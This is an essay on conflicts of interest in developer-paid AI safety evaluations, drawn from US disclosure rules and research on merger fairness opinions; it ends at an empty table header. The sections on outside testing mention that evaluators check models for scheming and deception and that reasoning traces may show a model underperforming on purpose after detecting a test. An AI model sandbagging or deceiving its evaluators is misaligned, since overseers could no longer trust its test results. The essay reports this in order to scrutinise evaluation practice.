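# Fairness opinions and commissioned AI safety evaluations: what disclosure rules for deal advisers suggest for evaluators paid by the developer

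## What a fairness opinion and a commissioned AI evaluation are

A fairness opinion is a letter in which a financial adviser, usually an investment bank, states whether the price in a proposed merger or sale of a company is fair, from a financial point of view, to a named group. That group is usually the shareholders of the company being sold. The company's board asks for the letter, and the company pays for it.

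A commissioned AI evaluation is a newer kind of document. The company that builds an AI model and decides whether to release it (the developer) asks an outside organisation (the evaluator) to test the model or to review the developer's own evidence that the model is safe. The developer supports the work with money, free use of the model or access the public does not have. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with making a biological weapon, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model.

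### What the bank states and what it leaves out

The bank applies a modest standard, which Davidoff (2006), in *Fairness Opinions*, describes as a threshold level of fairness. *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007), a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, states that the bank concludes only that the price falls within a fair range. The bank generally gives no opinion on whether the board could have got more or whether the company will be solvent after the deal.

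That range can be wide. A group of investors bought the video game maker Electronic Arts for $210 a share in cash, as Silver Lake, one of the buyers, announced when the deal closed. Goldman Sachs advised Electronic Arts and wrote the fairness opinion. Several of the bank's calculations appear in Electronic Arts' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator:

- Goldman took the forecasts of Electronic Arts' own management, estimated what a share would be worth at the end of each of three fiscal years, discounted those values to the present at 8.5% a year and added the expected dividends. This gave $157 to $236 a share.
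- It looked at 179 large cash takeovers since 2015 and at how far each buyer had paid above the last share price before news of the deal. The middle half of those premiums ran from 20% to 51%. Applied to Electronic Arts' price of $168.32, they gave $203 to $255.
- It repeated the exercise with about 480 takeovers and each target's highest price of the previous year, which gave $163 to $218.

The $210 price falls inside all three ranges, though it is near the bottom of the range based on takeover premiums and near the top of the range based on the yearly high. Any price from $203 to $218 would also have fallen inside all three. Across the company's 249.3 million outstanding shares, that $15 difference is worth about $3.7 billion. So a bank can honestly call a price fair while a great deal of money is still open to negotiation.

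The letter is also narrow in scope. The *Fairness Opinion Summary Guide* (2025), which the valuation firm Marshall & Stevens wrote for clients, warns that the opinion is not a recommendation to go ahead with the deal. The adviser does not assess the business case for the deal or whether the process that led to it was legally fair. Banks routinely add that they are not advising shareholders how to vote.

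Directors and shareholders both use the letter. Directors owe the company a duty of care, so they must inform themselves before they decide, and an outside opinion on the price is evidence that they did. Shareholders see the opinion, or a description of it, in the proxy statement, which the company sends out before a vote on the merger. They can dispute how much of the bank's work it includes. In the Electronic Arts deal, several people who said they were shareholders sued, alleging that the proxy statement left out material information. The company denied that it had to disclose more, but published extra detail to keep the suits from delaying the merger.

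### How the opinions became routine

No US statute requires a fairness opinion. Boards began to order them routinely after the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which matters well beyond Delaware because so many large US companies incorporate there.

The case concerned Trans Union, a company that earned most of its money by leasing railcars. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, wanted to sell it. He settled on $55 a share by working out how much a buyer could borrow and repay from Trans Union's cash flow, rather than what the company was worth. He took the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to offer it and demanded an answer within three days.

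The directors met on Saturday, September 20, 1980. They listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes and approved the merger after about two hours, without having read the agreement. Nobody had valued the company, whose shares had been trading at around $38. The chief financial officer told the board that $55 a share was at the low end of the fair range, but he had only studied whether a buyer could finance such a purchase. No director asked to see the study. Van Gorkom had not invited Trans Union's investment bank, and none of the directors was an investment banker or financial analyst.

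The court found the directors grossly negligent. The premium of $17 over the market price was no defence, because the directors believed the market undervalued the shares. Shareholders later approved the merger with 69.9% of the stock in favour, but the court held that the board had not told them all the material facts. It ordered judgment against the directors, with damages based on the fair value of the shareholders' stock.

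The majority also wrote that the law does not require fairness opinions from independent bankers. Several directors testified that a lawyer had told them this at the meeting. The court agreed that the advice, if he gave it, was correct, but it was no defence for directors who had no other sound information about value.

Company lawyers concluded that ordering a fairness opinion would give a board what the Trans Union directors lacked. Davidoff calls obtaining one an implicit requirement. He cites a study of mergers announced between 1994 and 2003, in which about 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers had obtained an opinion. An earlier study he cites put the figure for companies being bought at about 61%. Casey, Schiwek and colleagues (2026) write in *Technology M and A 2026*, a guide for practitioners, that boards of companies being bought still generally request one.

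Davidoff thinks that fairness opinions, as banks now prepare them, have little meaning. In his view, the valuations leave too much to the preparer's discretion and often depart from best practice, and the banks' conflicts of interest make this worse. History gives his complaint some support, because demand for the opinions grew out of directors' need for legal protection, and an opinion can meet that need fairly well even when the analysis behind it is mediocre.

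### What an evaluator does for a developer

AI developers' use of outside experts grew up around voluntary safety policies, not a court ruling like *Van Gorkom*. In these policies, a developer sets safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. One threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical two-stage process. The developer's staff first assess whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test how well those work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside experts may contribute at either stage.

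In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT distinguishes three forms of such work.

In independent testing, the form of evaluation closest to what an outsider would expect, the evaluator applies its own methods to the model and reaches its own finding about some capability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside organisations tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme or deceive, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model. Those testing cybersecurity and biology received versions with and without safeguards, so that they could measure the underlying ability. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, which may show that a model is underperforming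 on purpose because it has detected a test.

A methodology review leaves the experiments to the developer. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, to reach its "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It ran that retraining itself and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI's reason was that experiments of this size need infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. The reviewers were therefore checking work they could not easily have done themselves.

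In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgment in a survey. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of each model that would answer any request, even harmful ones. The experts devised their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to carrying out such a scenario in the real world.

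"Third-party" work can therefore include more than checking the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum sorts this work by purpose, and one of its categories is outside help that mainly adds expertise or staff during a busy period of testing. Such help does little to verify the developer's claims about safety, and a reader told only that outside experts took part will not know which kind of help they gave.

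The public learns of the findings mainly through the system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. OpenAI's system cards include summaries of outside evaluations. Some evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have also published longer accounts of their own, after OpenAI reviewed them under contract terms discussed later.

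The developer decides whether to release the model and considers outside findings alongside its own tests. It is hard to tell how much those findings affect the decision. The best-documented case is gpt-oss, where reviewers' comments changed the final retraining procedure and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reports that the biology experts' scores were part of the overall assessment. It gives no example of an outside finding that delayed or stopped a release.

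### The structure they share

A board that has negotiated a merger usually wants to sign it, and a developer that has spent heavily on a model usually wants to release it. Each chooses and pays the expert who examines its plan, and supplies much of the material the expert uses. For example, Goldman worked from forecasts by Electronic Arts' management, and OpenAI's evaluators test the versions of the model that OpenAI chooses to share.

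This creates a conflict of interest, which is the risk to judgment that arises when someone who has agreed to give an impartial view stands to gain from a particular answer. A conflict does not prove that the person acted improperly. A bank with a large stake in a deal may still value the company correctly.

US regulators also distinguished between disclosing a possible conflict and admitting an actual one when they wrote their disclosure rule for fairness opinions. Many banks earn a success fee, which the client owes only if the deal closes. Two commenters asked FINRA to clarify that having such a fee is not an admission of an actual conflict. FINRA declined to add this to the rule but explained that it does not presume a conflict merely because a bank makes the disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approving the rule in the Federal Register (2007), reasoned that the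 disclosure alerts shareholders that a conflict "may exist".

Both kinds of client may sincerely want the truth, even if one answer would be much more convenient. Directors who sell a company too cheaply can be sued, as Trans Union's were. A developer has reasons to learn that a model is dangerous before outsiders do, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one purpose of outside testing.

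The conflict matters more because the people who rely on the expert cannot check the work. Shareholders can read the bank's ranges, but they cannot examine the company from inside or question the managers who made the forecasts. Readers of a system card are in a weaker position. Anyone can test a released model, but the evaluator may have used an early version, or one without safeguards, that the developer never makes public. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that exact replication may be infeasible even for a qualified outside assessor, because it can require company secrets or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. It also notes that the field has no technical standards for these evaluations, which makes results hard to compare. Davidoff raised much the same objection to fairness opinions. When experts have wide discretion over method, a client's preferences can influence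 the result without anyone falsifying a number.

Unlike shareholders, who can vote against a merger, the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote on its release, and many will never read the system card.

FINRA and the SEC let a bank that advises on a merger keep its success fee and its other business with the parties, but the bank must disclose both in its fairness opinion if it has reason to know that public shareholders will see the opinion. That rule addresses an expert whose pay may depend on whether the deal closes. OpenAI says it never makes an evaluator's payment depend on the results. If so, can readers of a system card learn what they need to know about the evaluator from disclosures designed for banks?

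## How deal advisers are paid, and whether the pay biases their opinions

When a board hires a bank to help sell its company, they sign an engagement letter that sets out the bank's duties and pay. Besides writing the fairness opinion, the bank usually does other work, which may include looking for buyers, helping to negotiate and advising on the structure of the deal. Most of its pay is for this other work, and most of it is due only if the deal closes.

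### The parts of the fee

*Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers* (Calomiris and Hitscherich, 2005) describes three payments to the bank. A retainer is due when the board signs the engagement letter, or over the following months. An opinion fee is due when the bank is ready to deliver its fairness opinion. The success fee is usually much larger than the other two combined.

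The client can often deduct what it has already paid from the success fee. *Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and What Can Be Done About It?* (Bebchuk and Kahan, 1989) describes terms like these in Campeau's 1986 takeover of Allied Stores. Goldman Sachs was to receive $1 million whether or not the deal closed. If it closed, Goldman would also receive one third of one percent of the price paid for Allied's shares (about $13 million), minus the $1 million. About $12 million therefore depended on closing.

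Sellers most often set the success fee as a constant percentage of the deal's value. Flat fees are more common among buyers, because an adviser paid a percentage would earn more if the buyer paid a higher price.

Calomiris and Hitscherich collected data on the fees in 170 cash takeovers announced between 1994 and 2002. The sellers' banks earned $4.24 million on average, or about 1% of the deal's value. In deals of $1 billion or more, the average was $12.15 million, but only 0.56% of the value. Retainers and opinion fees together averaged less than 16% of the total fee, and in 65 of the 170 deals the bank had no fixed fee. In two larger examples from Davidoff, AT&T's adviser expected about $29 million and Maytag's about $17.4 million, and roughly 90% of each fee depended on the deal going through.

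An opinion fee should protect the bank's judgment because the client owes the fee whatever the bank concludes, though some contracts guarantee this more firmly than others. Plains Resources, an oil company, agreed to pay its adviser $1 million for an opinion regardless of the conclusion. In the merger that created NYSE Group, one bank was to receive $500,000 on signing its engagement letter and $1.5 million on delivering its opinion. When a fee depends on delivery, a bank may not receive it if it cannot call the price fair and so never writes the opinion.

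The engagement letter doesn't cover the business that the bank hopes to win later. Salomon Brothers had earned about $4.5 million from Investors Diversified Services in the three years before it advised that company on a merger. A bank in that position has an interest in keeping that income as well as in completing the deal. The buyer can also give the bank work later, since it will control the combined company.

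### What a favourable opinion is worth to the bank

A simple formula puts these pieces together. Let p1 be the chance that the deal closes if the bank finds the price fair, and p0 the chance that it closes if the bank does not. S is the success fee, after any crediting. R is the future business that the bank expects to gain from a favourable opinion, and L is what it expects that opinion to cost in lawsuits and lost reputation. The bank's gain from a favourable opinion is then:

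G = (p1 − p0)S + R − L

In an invented example, a bank stands to earn a $2 million opinion fee and another $18 million if the deal closes. A favourable opinion raises the chance of closing from 10% to 90%, so the first term is 0.8 × $18 million, or $14.4 million. This excludes the opinion fee, which the client owes whatever the letter concludes. A bank that doubts the price will therefore lose money by saying so unless L exceeds R by more than $14.4 million. Since L is an expected cost, a 5% risk of losing $100 million adds only $5 million to it.

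The result depends heavily on how much the opinion changes the odds that the deal closes. If the deal would have a 70% chance of closing even without this bank's approval, perhaps because the buyer would raise its offer, the first term falls to $3.6 million. That may happen fairly often, because the New York City bar association told regulators that a bank with doubts normally warns the board before the directors meet, and that the parties then renegotiate the deal or abandon it.

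The first term is the same size whether the price is generous or poor, so only L can restrain the bank. L should be close to zero for a good price and should rise as the price gets worse. How well L restrains a bank depends on how bad a price must be before approving it becomes risky.

Abolishing success fees may not solve the problem, because banks also want future work. Bebchuk and Kahan point out that managers choose the bank, and that word would spread quickly if a bank caused a deal to fail by insisting on a higher price. They think the prospect of future work may influence banks much more than the fee in any one transaction. Davidoff cites a 1996 Delaware case about the convenience store chain Dairy Mart, in which the court noted evidence that a bank had changed its opinion from negative to positive at management's request, to secure later business.

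Even within a single deal, a bank that charges only for work done will lose the remaining work if its opinion ends the merger. Bebchuk and Kahan conclude that success fees and fixed fees differ only in degree. The success fee gives the bank a stronger incentive to favor the deal, mainly because it also covers months of work the bank has already done. Bebchuk and Kahan add a social influence that the formula omits. Bankers who have spent those months with the managers, sometimes fighting off a hostile bidder together, may come to share the managers' view of the deal.

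### How much room the bank has

Wide ranges like those in the Electronic Arts valuation are common, and they keep L low. Bebchuk and Kahan give the example of two analysts who agree that a company will make $100,000 a year indefinitely. One discounts those profits at 8% a year and values the company at $1.25 million. The other uses 10% and gets $1 million. The gap widens if the first analyst also expects profits to grow by 4% a year and the second expects 2%. The growth rate is then subtracted from the discount rate before dividing, which gives values of $2.5 million and $1.25 million. An offer of $2 million would be too low by the first estimate and generous by the second, though neither analyst has done anything improper.

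Davidoff's example comes from a 2005 lawsuit over PFPC, a subsidiary of the bank PNC. The experts for the two sides accepted essentially the same management forecasts, which removed the largest source of disagreement. Their discounted cash flow values were still $21.35 and $61.76 a share. The judge's own calculation gave $32.08.

"Fair" might also mean the company's value on its own, the price an auction would bring, or the price that hard bargaining with one buyer would produce. Banks apply different tests to different deals. In a friendly merger, they ask whether a reasonable board could accept the price. In a hostile bid, they ask whether the price is "adequate", meaning roughly that nobody could get better terms. The same bank could therefore call $50 a share fair in a merger that the managers want and inadequate in a takeover that they oppose, without contradicting itself.

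During the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, the same bank found J.P. Morgan's offer of $2 a share fair and, eight days later, found $10 fair. *How Fair are Fairness Opinions?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) discusses how both findings could be correct. Logically they can be, since any price above an acceptable minimum is also acceptable, and Bear Stearns was close to bankruptcy. But an opinion that would have supported either price gave shareholders little help in judging whether $2 was the best they could get.

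A bank faces modest legal risk if its opinion stays within the defensible range. When Bebchuk and Kahan wrote, shareholders who sued a bank had to show that it had knowingly misrepresented something in its opinion. Bebchuk and Kahan argue that even under a negligence standard, a bank would not be liable for an opinion it could reasonably justify.

They are equally doubtful that concern for reputation keeps banks' opinions unbiased. The investment bank Dillon Read told the directors of the food company Stokely-Van Camp that $55 a share was a fair price in a management buyout. Quaker Oats later paid $77. In a later case, a federal court still gave weight to a Dillon Read opinion. Managers and their law firms know how particular banks behave, but judges and shareholders mostly know the famous names, so a bank can become known among managers as accommodating without losing its public reputation.

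### The defence of success fees

Boards have practical reasons to pay this way. A failed merger leaves the seller with costs but no deal, and directors want to pay large banking fees only if a transaction takes place, as the trade publication Governance Intelligence notes. The bank risks working for months for very little, and it charges for that risk. In Calomiris and Hitscherich's sample, a wholly fixed fee would have been lower than a wholly contingent one by about 0.75% of the deal's expected value, other things being equal, which is a large difference when the average fee is about 1%.

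The more important argument is that a bank paid a percentage of the price earns more when shareholders do. Calomiris and Hitscherich call this the "benign" view, as opposed to the "jaundiced" view that success fees lead banks to approve poor offers. They add that a bank has little to gain from approving an offer that shareholders will reject, since a failed deal pays no success fee. The benign view is more persuasive when there are several bidders, because the bank can advise against one offer and still expect a sale. Of the 170 deals they studied, 102 involved an auction or more than one interested buyer.

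Courts generally accept contingent fees, and FINRA's Rule 5150 requires their disclosure but doesn't ban them. In a 2011 case about the sale of the chip designer Atheros to Qualcomm, the Delaware Court of Chancery called such fees "undoubtedly routine", according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Atheros Communications, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*. The court objected only because Atheros had not told shareholders that about 98% of its adviser's fee depended on closing. Judges have sometimes been more suspicious. Davidoff cites a 2005 ruling on the cable company Tele-Communications, in which the same court thought a contingent fee of about $40 million raised a serious question about whether the bank could advise a committee of directors independently.

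The incentive argument does not apply to the Atheros fee, which was a flat sum according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Delays Shareholders Meeting Called to Approve Merger*. The bank would have earned nothing extra by negotiating a higher price, but it would have lost almost the whole fee if the deal had failed.

Percentage fees do better because they rise with the price, but they give the bank only a weak incentive to seek a higher one. Bebchuk and Kahan imagine a bank that will receive 0.1% of the sale price. The buyer has offered $100 million, and the bank could press for $110 million. If it succeeds, its fee rises from $100,000 to $110,000, but if the buyer walks away, it gets nothing. Pressing for more therefore raises the bank's expected fee only if the chance of losing the deal is below about 9%.

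Shareholders can take a larger risk than the bank, because they still own the company if the buyer leaves. Suppose the company is worth $90 million on its own. Holding out gives shareholders $110 million if the buyer agrees and $90 million if the buyer leaves. On average, that beats accepting $100 million as long as the chance of the buyer leaving is below 50%. If that chance is between 9% and 50%, shareholders should want to hold out and the bank should want to settle.

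A fee that rises with the price gives the bank a reason to prefer a good sale to a bad one, but no reason to prefer keeping the company to selling it. If the company in the example were instead worth $105 million on its own and no buyer would pay more than $100 million, a sale would cost shareholders $5 million. The bank would earn $100,000 from the sale and nothing if the company stayed independent, and a larger percentage would widen that difference in its pay.

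The bank normally dates its fairness opinion on the day the board votes. By then the bargaining is largely over, so if a percentage fee has improved the price, it has already done so. The directors must still accept or refuse the deal, which is the decision the fee distorts most.

### Studies that compare fee arrangements

Calomiris and Hitscherich tested whether success fees lead banks to approve low offers. If they do, sellers whose banks had more fixed pay should receive higher premiums. They studied completed, friendly, all-cash deals worth more than $100 million and measured each premium against the share price four weeks before the announcement.

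They found no such pattern. The average premium was 58.9% in the 65 deals with no fixed fee and 50.5% in the 53 deals with the highest fixed share, the opposite of the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference was an artefact, because a high premium makes a percentage fee larger and so shrinks the fixed share. After they corrected for this, the average for the deals with the highest fixed share rose to 55.7%. Regressions that allowed for the target's debt and the volatility of its shares found no relationship either. Whether the seller's bank had worked for the buyer before also did not seem to matter. The average premium was 53.4% in the 30 deals with such a tie and 54.9% in the other 140.

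These results are evidence against a very large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Premiums varied so much from deal to deal that, given the reported standard errors, a prior tie to the buyer could have lowered the premium by ten percentage points. For a company worth $500 million, that would cost shareholders $50 million.

*Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, by Cain and Denis, examined valuations in negotiated mergers between 1998 and 2005. The sample contained more than 500 valuations, according to the University of Notre Dame's announcement, *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012). Banks advising buyers were more optimistic about the target than banks advising the target itself, and leading banks were more accurate than lesser ones. The share of the fee that depended on the deal closing was unrelated to accuracy.

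In the doctoral dissertation *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Cain found that buyers' banks on average valued the target well above the price their client was offering, which made the purchase look like a bargain. Sellers' banks valued the target accurately on average. The buyers' banks' optimism is consistent with wanting the deal to close, but it was no greater when more of the fee was contingent or when the bank had earlier ties to the parties.

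Shareholders seem more distrustful. Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that shareholders of both companies discount deals in which the advising banks provide fairness opinions. The discount was smaller when the adviser had a strong reputation. This result and Cain and Denis's finding about leading banks suggest that reputation restrains banks more than Bebchuk and Kahan thought. Here too, whether the fee was contingent had no apparent effect.

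Three research teams looked for a link with contingent fees and found none. The simplest explanation is that success fees do little harm. Another is that the studies compared large incentives with larger ones. If an $8 million success fee is enough to decide a doubtful case, a researcher comparing it with an $18 million fee will see no difference. The prospect of future business could also hide a difference, since a bank paid a fixed fee also wants to be hired again.

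### Studies that look inside the valuation

Shaffer (2019), in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, tested whether banks work backwards from the agreed price, using discounted cash flow valuations of public companies from 2006 to 2016. Nobody can observe a company's true value, so he focused on the discount rate, for which finance theory and industry practice give fairly clear guidance. He estimated what each rate should have been and checked whether the bank's departures from it varied with the deal price.

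When the agreed premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate about 0.1 percentage points higher. A higher rate reduces the estimated value, which makes a low price look better. In a typical valuation, the change lowered the estimate by the equivalent of about 1.5 points of premium, or around 30% of the 5-point difference. The pattern weakened in later years, especially among investment banks. Shaffer thinks this was probably because the Delaware Court of Chancery had criticised Goldman Sachs for fitting a valuation to a deal after the fact.

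He also found that the valuations were informative. A few mergers collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after shareholders had received the bank's figures. Among these companies, the ones that banks had valued more highly went on to earn better returns, even after he allowed for the shareholders' lost premium. The sample was small, but failed mergers are one of the few settings where researchers can see how a company performs after a bank has valued it for a sale. Shaffer's evidence is consistent with a bank that knows a lot about the company but skews its valuation towards the deal price.

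Banks have similar freedom when they choose comparable companies. The bank picks a group of similar listed firms, works out how the market values them relative to their sales or profits, and applies that multiple to the target. Choosing cheaper firms makes the target look cheaper. *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (Yost, 2024) describes how Yost and three co-authors studied mergers completed between 2000 and 2015. For each opinion, they considered every group of peers the bank could have chosen from the target's broad industry and calculated where the bank's actual choice ranked among them.

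The researchers then used a change in the law. In 2007 a Delaware ruling and a new statute made it more attractive for shareholders to have a judge set the value of their shares, a procedure called appraisal. The researchers compared companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere, before and after the change. Compared with the others, the Delaware companies' peer groups fell in the ranking by 16.2% of the sample average, and their cash flow valuations fell by 5.2% relative to the deal price. When further rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 reduced the threat of lawsuits, valuations returned to about their earlier level.

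The reversal makes coincidence unlikely, but the size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the paper used 663 opinions and estimated the fall in peer values at 32.8%, according to Duke University's *Summary of "The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations"* (2021).

This bears on L in the formula. Valuations were lower where the risk of a lawsuit was greater, which made the agreed price easier to defend, although one would expect that risk to make a bank more careful about approving a low price. The tactic may have worked, since appraisal petitions rose by 7.0% among Delaware targets with low-valued peers and by 11.4% among those with high-valued peers. The shift toward lower valuations was stronger in management buyouts and in deals where the chief executive negotiated without an independent committee of directors.

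In *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions*, Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022) seem to find the opposite. Banks in their data tend to choose large, fast-growing peers with high multiples, and the researchers take this as evidence that sellers' advisers use the comparison to bargain for a higher price.

The two results can both be true, because Eaton and colleagues describe the banks' usual choices, while Yost's team describes how Delaware opinions changed relative to others when lawsuits became more likely. A bank could generally favour expensive peers but choose somewhat cheaper ones when its client needs protection. Eaton and colleagues also found that standard industry codes, particularly the more detailed ones, are a poor guide to which firms banks treat as comparable. Yost's team drew its alternative peer groups from a broader version of those codes, so its rankings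 are probably rough. But an error that affected Delaware and non-Delaware companies equally would not produce the change the team found. Both studies suggest that banks choose peers to suit the client's needs.

### What selection hides

Public records contain almost no unfavourable opinions on friendly mergers, but this is weaker evidence against the banks than it may seem. Suppose that one bank objects privately to 20 of every 100 proposed deals, and the parties raise the price in 15 and drop the other five. The bank will publish 95 favourable opinions and no unfavourable ones. A bank that never objects will publish 100 favourable opinions, so an outsider sees only approval from both. Calomiris and Hitscherich make this point in the banks' defence, but it also limits their own study, which includes only completed deals.

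Their comparison of premiums also cannot show whether the shareholders would have done better by keeping the company, because a premium measures how much a buyer paid above the market price. The case for success fees is weakest on this question. Boards do not choose fee arrangements at random. A company that expects to be hard to sell may offer its bank a different contract than a company with several eager bidders would, and the same difficulty may affect the price.

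The decision to order an opinion also causes problems. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied mergers from 1994 to 2003. Davidoff's figures on how many companies obtain an opinion come from this research. Opinions obtained by sellers did not affect deal outcomes. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and lower still when several advisers gave one. But when the deal was announced, the buyer's share return was 2.3% lower if it had an opinion, especially if it was paying a high premium.

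The lower premiums suggest that an opinion helps buyers bargain, but the poor share returns suggest that investors expect trouble from these deals. Investors may distrust the banks. Directors may also order an opinion when they already expect shareholders to dislike a purchase, in which case opinions would accompany bad deals without causing them. Makhija and Narayanan found evidence that boards seek opinions as legal cover against unhappy shareholders.

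Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to separate the two explanations using hand-collected data on deals from 1996 to 2011. After correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to obtain an opinion, she found no harm to shareholders' wealth and some evidence of a benefit. Such corrections depend on how well the researcher has modelled that choice, so her result weakens the case that opinions hurt shareholders without fully overturning it. She also studied the effect of having any opinion at all, so her result does not show whether a bank without a success fee would have written a better one.

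Australia's public record includes some of the negative opinions that are missing from the American one. Australian law requires an independent expert's report in certain takeovers, where the buyer already has a stake in the target or shares directors with it. *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* examines these reports, which sometimes conclude that an offer is "neither fair nor reasonable". Because the rejection is public, researchers can follow what the bidder does next, such as raising its offer. In the United States, a bank that objects to an offer usually tells only the board and may never write a letter.

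## What deal advisers must disclose

Several parties must tell shareholders about a deal adviser's conflicts of interest. FINRA's Rule 5150 applies to the bank that writes the fairness opinion, and Item 1015 of the SEC's Regulation M-A applies to the company that passes the opinion on to shareholders. Directors of Delaware companies have a broader duty to disclose whatever matters to a shareholder vote, and lawsuits over that duty have produced the most demanding requirements.

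### When FINRA's rule applies

Posner reports in *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions* that FINRA had been working on the rule since 2004. According to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2007), FINRA pursued the rule because it worried that fairness opinions did not adequately alert shareholders to potential conflicts, such as a success fee or the adviser's other paid work for either company. The SEC received eight comment letters and approved the rule in October 2007. It took effect that December as NASD Rule 2290 and became Rule 5150 a year later.

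FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires disclosure if the bank "knows or has reason to know", when it issues the opinion to the board, that the company will provide or describe the opinion to its public shareholders. Because "reason to know" is enough, a bank cannot avoid the duty by not asking what the board will do with the opinion. If a listed company needs a shareholder vote on a merger, its bank will almost always have reason to know. The rule does not cover an opinion written only for the owners of a private company.

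The rule applies only to FINRA's members, which are US brokerage firms. A valuation firm that is not a member can write a fairness opinion without making these disclosures, though the company and its directors still have their own duties.

### The six disclosures

Paragraph (a)(1) requires the bank to disclose whether it has advised any party to the deal. If it has, it must also disclose whether any of its pay, for the advice or for the opinion, depends on the deal closing. The rule does not forbid a success fee or limit its size.

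One commenter wanted banks to disclose the amount of the success fee. FINRA replied that shareholders need only know that the arrangement exists. The SEC agreed, reasoning that a description is enough to show that the bank gains if the deal closes. A bank can therefore use the same wording whether 10% or 98% of its fee depends on the deal closing. Shareholders learn that the success fee S in the earlier formula is greater than zero, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

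Paragraph (a)(2) extends the disclosure duty to any other significant payment that depends on closing, such as a fee for lending the buyer money for the purchase. Commenters complained that large firms would struggle to track small payments and asked for a minimum amount. FINRA added the word "significant" but did not set a minimum.

Paragraph (a)(3) covers the bank's wider business with the companies. The bank must disclose any material relationship with any party to the deal that involved pay during the past two years. It must also disclose a future paid relationship if both sides understand that they are contemplating one. Several commenters objected that this was too broad and might force banks to reveal confidential work. FINRA kept the requirement and clarified that the bank must identify each relationship but, again, need not disclose the amounts.

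The phrase "mutually understood" excludes much of R, the hoped-for future business in the earlier formula. A bank that expects a grateful buyer to hire it next year does not have to disclose that expectation if the two have never discussed it. The two-year limit also excludes older ties, including part of Salomon Brothers' work for Investors Diversified Services.

Paragraph (a)(4) concerns information the client gave the bank. If the bank independently verified any information that formed a substantial basis for its opinion, it must say so and describe what it checked. FINRA first proposed that banks list every category of such information, verified or not. Commenters said it was unclear what "verify" meant, and one said banks usually could not verify the information anyway. FINRA dropped the list and accepted a blanket statement, already common in practice, that the bank had verified nothing.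 Readers of such a statement learn that the bank relied on management's forecasts without verifying them, but not which forecasts the valuation depended on.

Under paragraph (a)(5), the bank must disclose whether a fairness committee, an internal group that reviews fairness opinions, approved or issued the opinion. One commenter feared that this disclosure would make a committee's opinion look better than it was. FINRA replied that opinions approved by a committee following the required procedures are generally less susceptible to conflicts.

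The last disclosure concerns the pay that executives, directors and employees will receive from the deal. FINRA originally wanted banks to have a process for weighing those benefits against what shareholders receive, because the insiders who gain from a merger generally also choose the bank. Commenters replied that banks lack expertise in executive pay and that the question lies outside a fairness opinion. Under paragraph (a)(6) as adopted, the bank need only disclose whether it expresses a view on the matter, so it can comply by stating that it expresses none.

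### The bank's internal procedures

Paragraph (b) requires a bank to have written procedures for approving fairness opinions. The procedures must cover when the bank will use a fairness committee and, if it uses one, how it selects members, what qualifications they need and how it promotes a balanced review. People outside the deal team must review and approve the opinion as part of the committee's work. With or without a committee, the bank needs a process for deciding whether its valuation methods are appropriate.

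FINRA's draft would have excluded people who "advise" the deal team as well as those who serve on it. FINRA removed the word after commenters pointed out that a bank's valuation specialists often advise both the team and the committee. It also said that membership of the team depends on the substance of a person's work, not on whether they received the documents or attended certain meetings.

A reviewer from outside the deal team should be less exposed to the social influence that Bebchuk and Kahan described. But the reviewer still works for the same bank, which will collect the success fee. The rule also doesn't require a committee for every opinion or require the bank to publish its procedures.

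### What Item 1015 adds

FINRA modelled its clause on material relationships on an existing SEC rule, Item 1015(b)(4) of Regulation M-A, but dropped the requirement to state amounts. The SEC wrote Item 1015 for going-private deals, in which a company or an affiliate, such as a controlling shareholder, buys out the public investors and the shares stop trading. The whole item applies to those deals. Paragraph (b) also applies to an ordinary merger, under the SEC's rules for proxy statements, if the proxy statement refers to a report or opinion from an outside party. A tender offer, in which a buyer asks shareholders to sell to it directly without a vote, generally falls outside Item 1015 unless it is also a going-private deal.

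The company must identify the adviser and describe its qualifications and how it was chosen. It must disclose whether the adviser recommended the price or the company set it. It must also summarise the opinion, including the adviser's methods, the instructions it received and any limits the client placed on its investigation.

| | Rule 5150 | Item 1015(b) |
|---|---|---|
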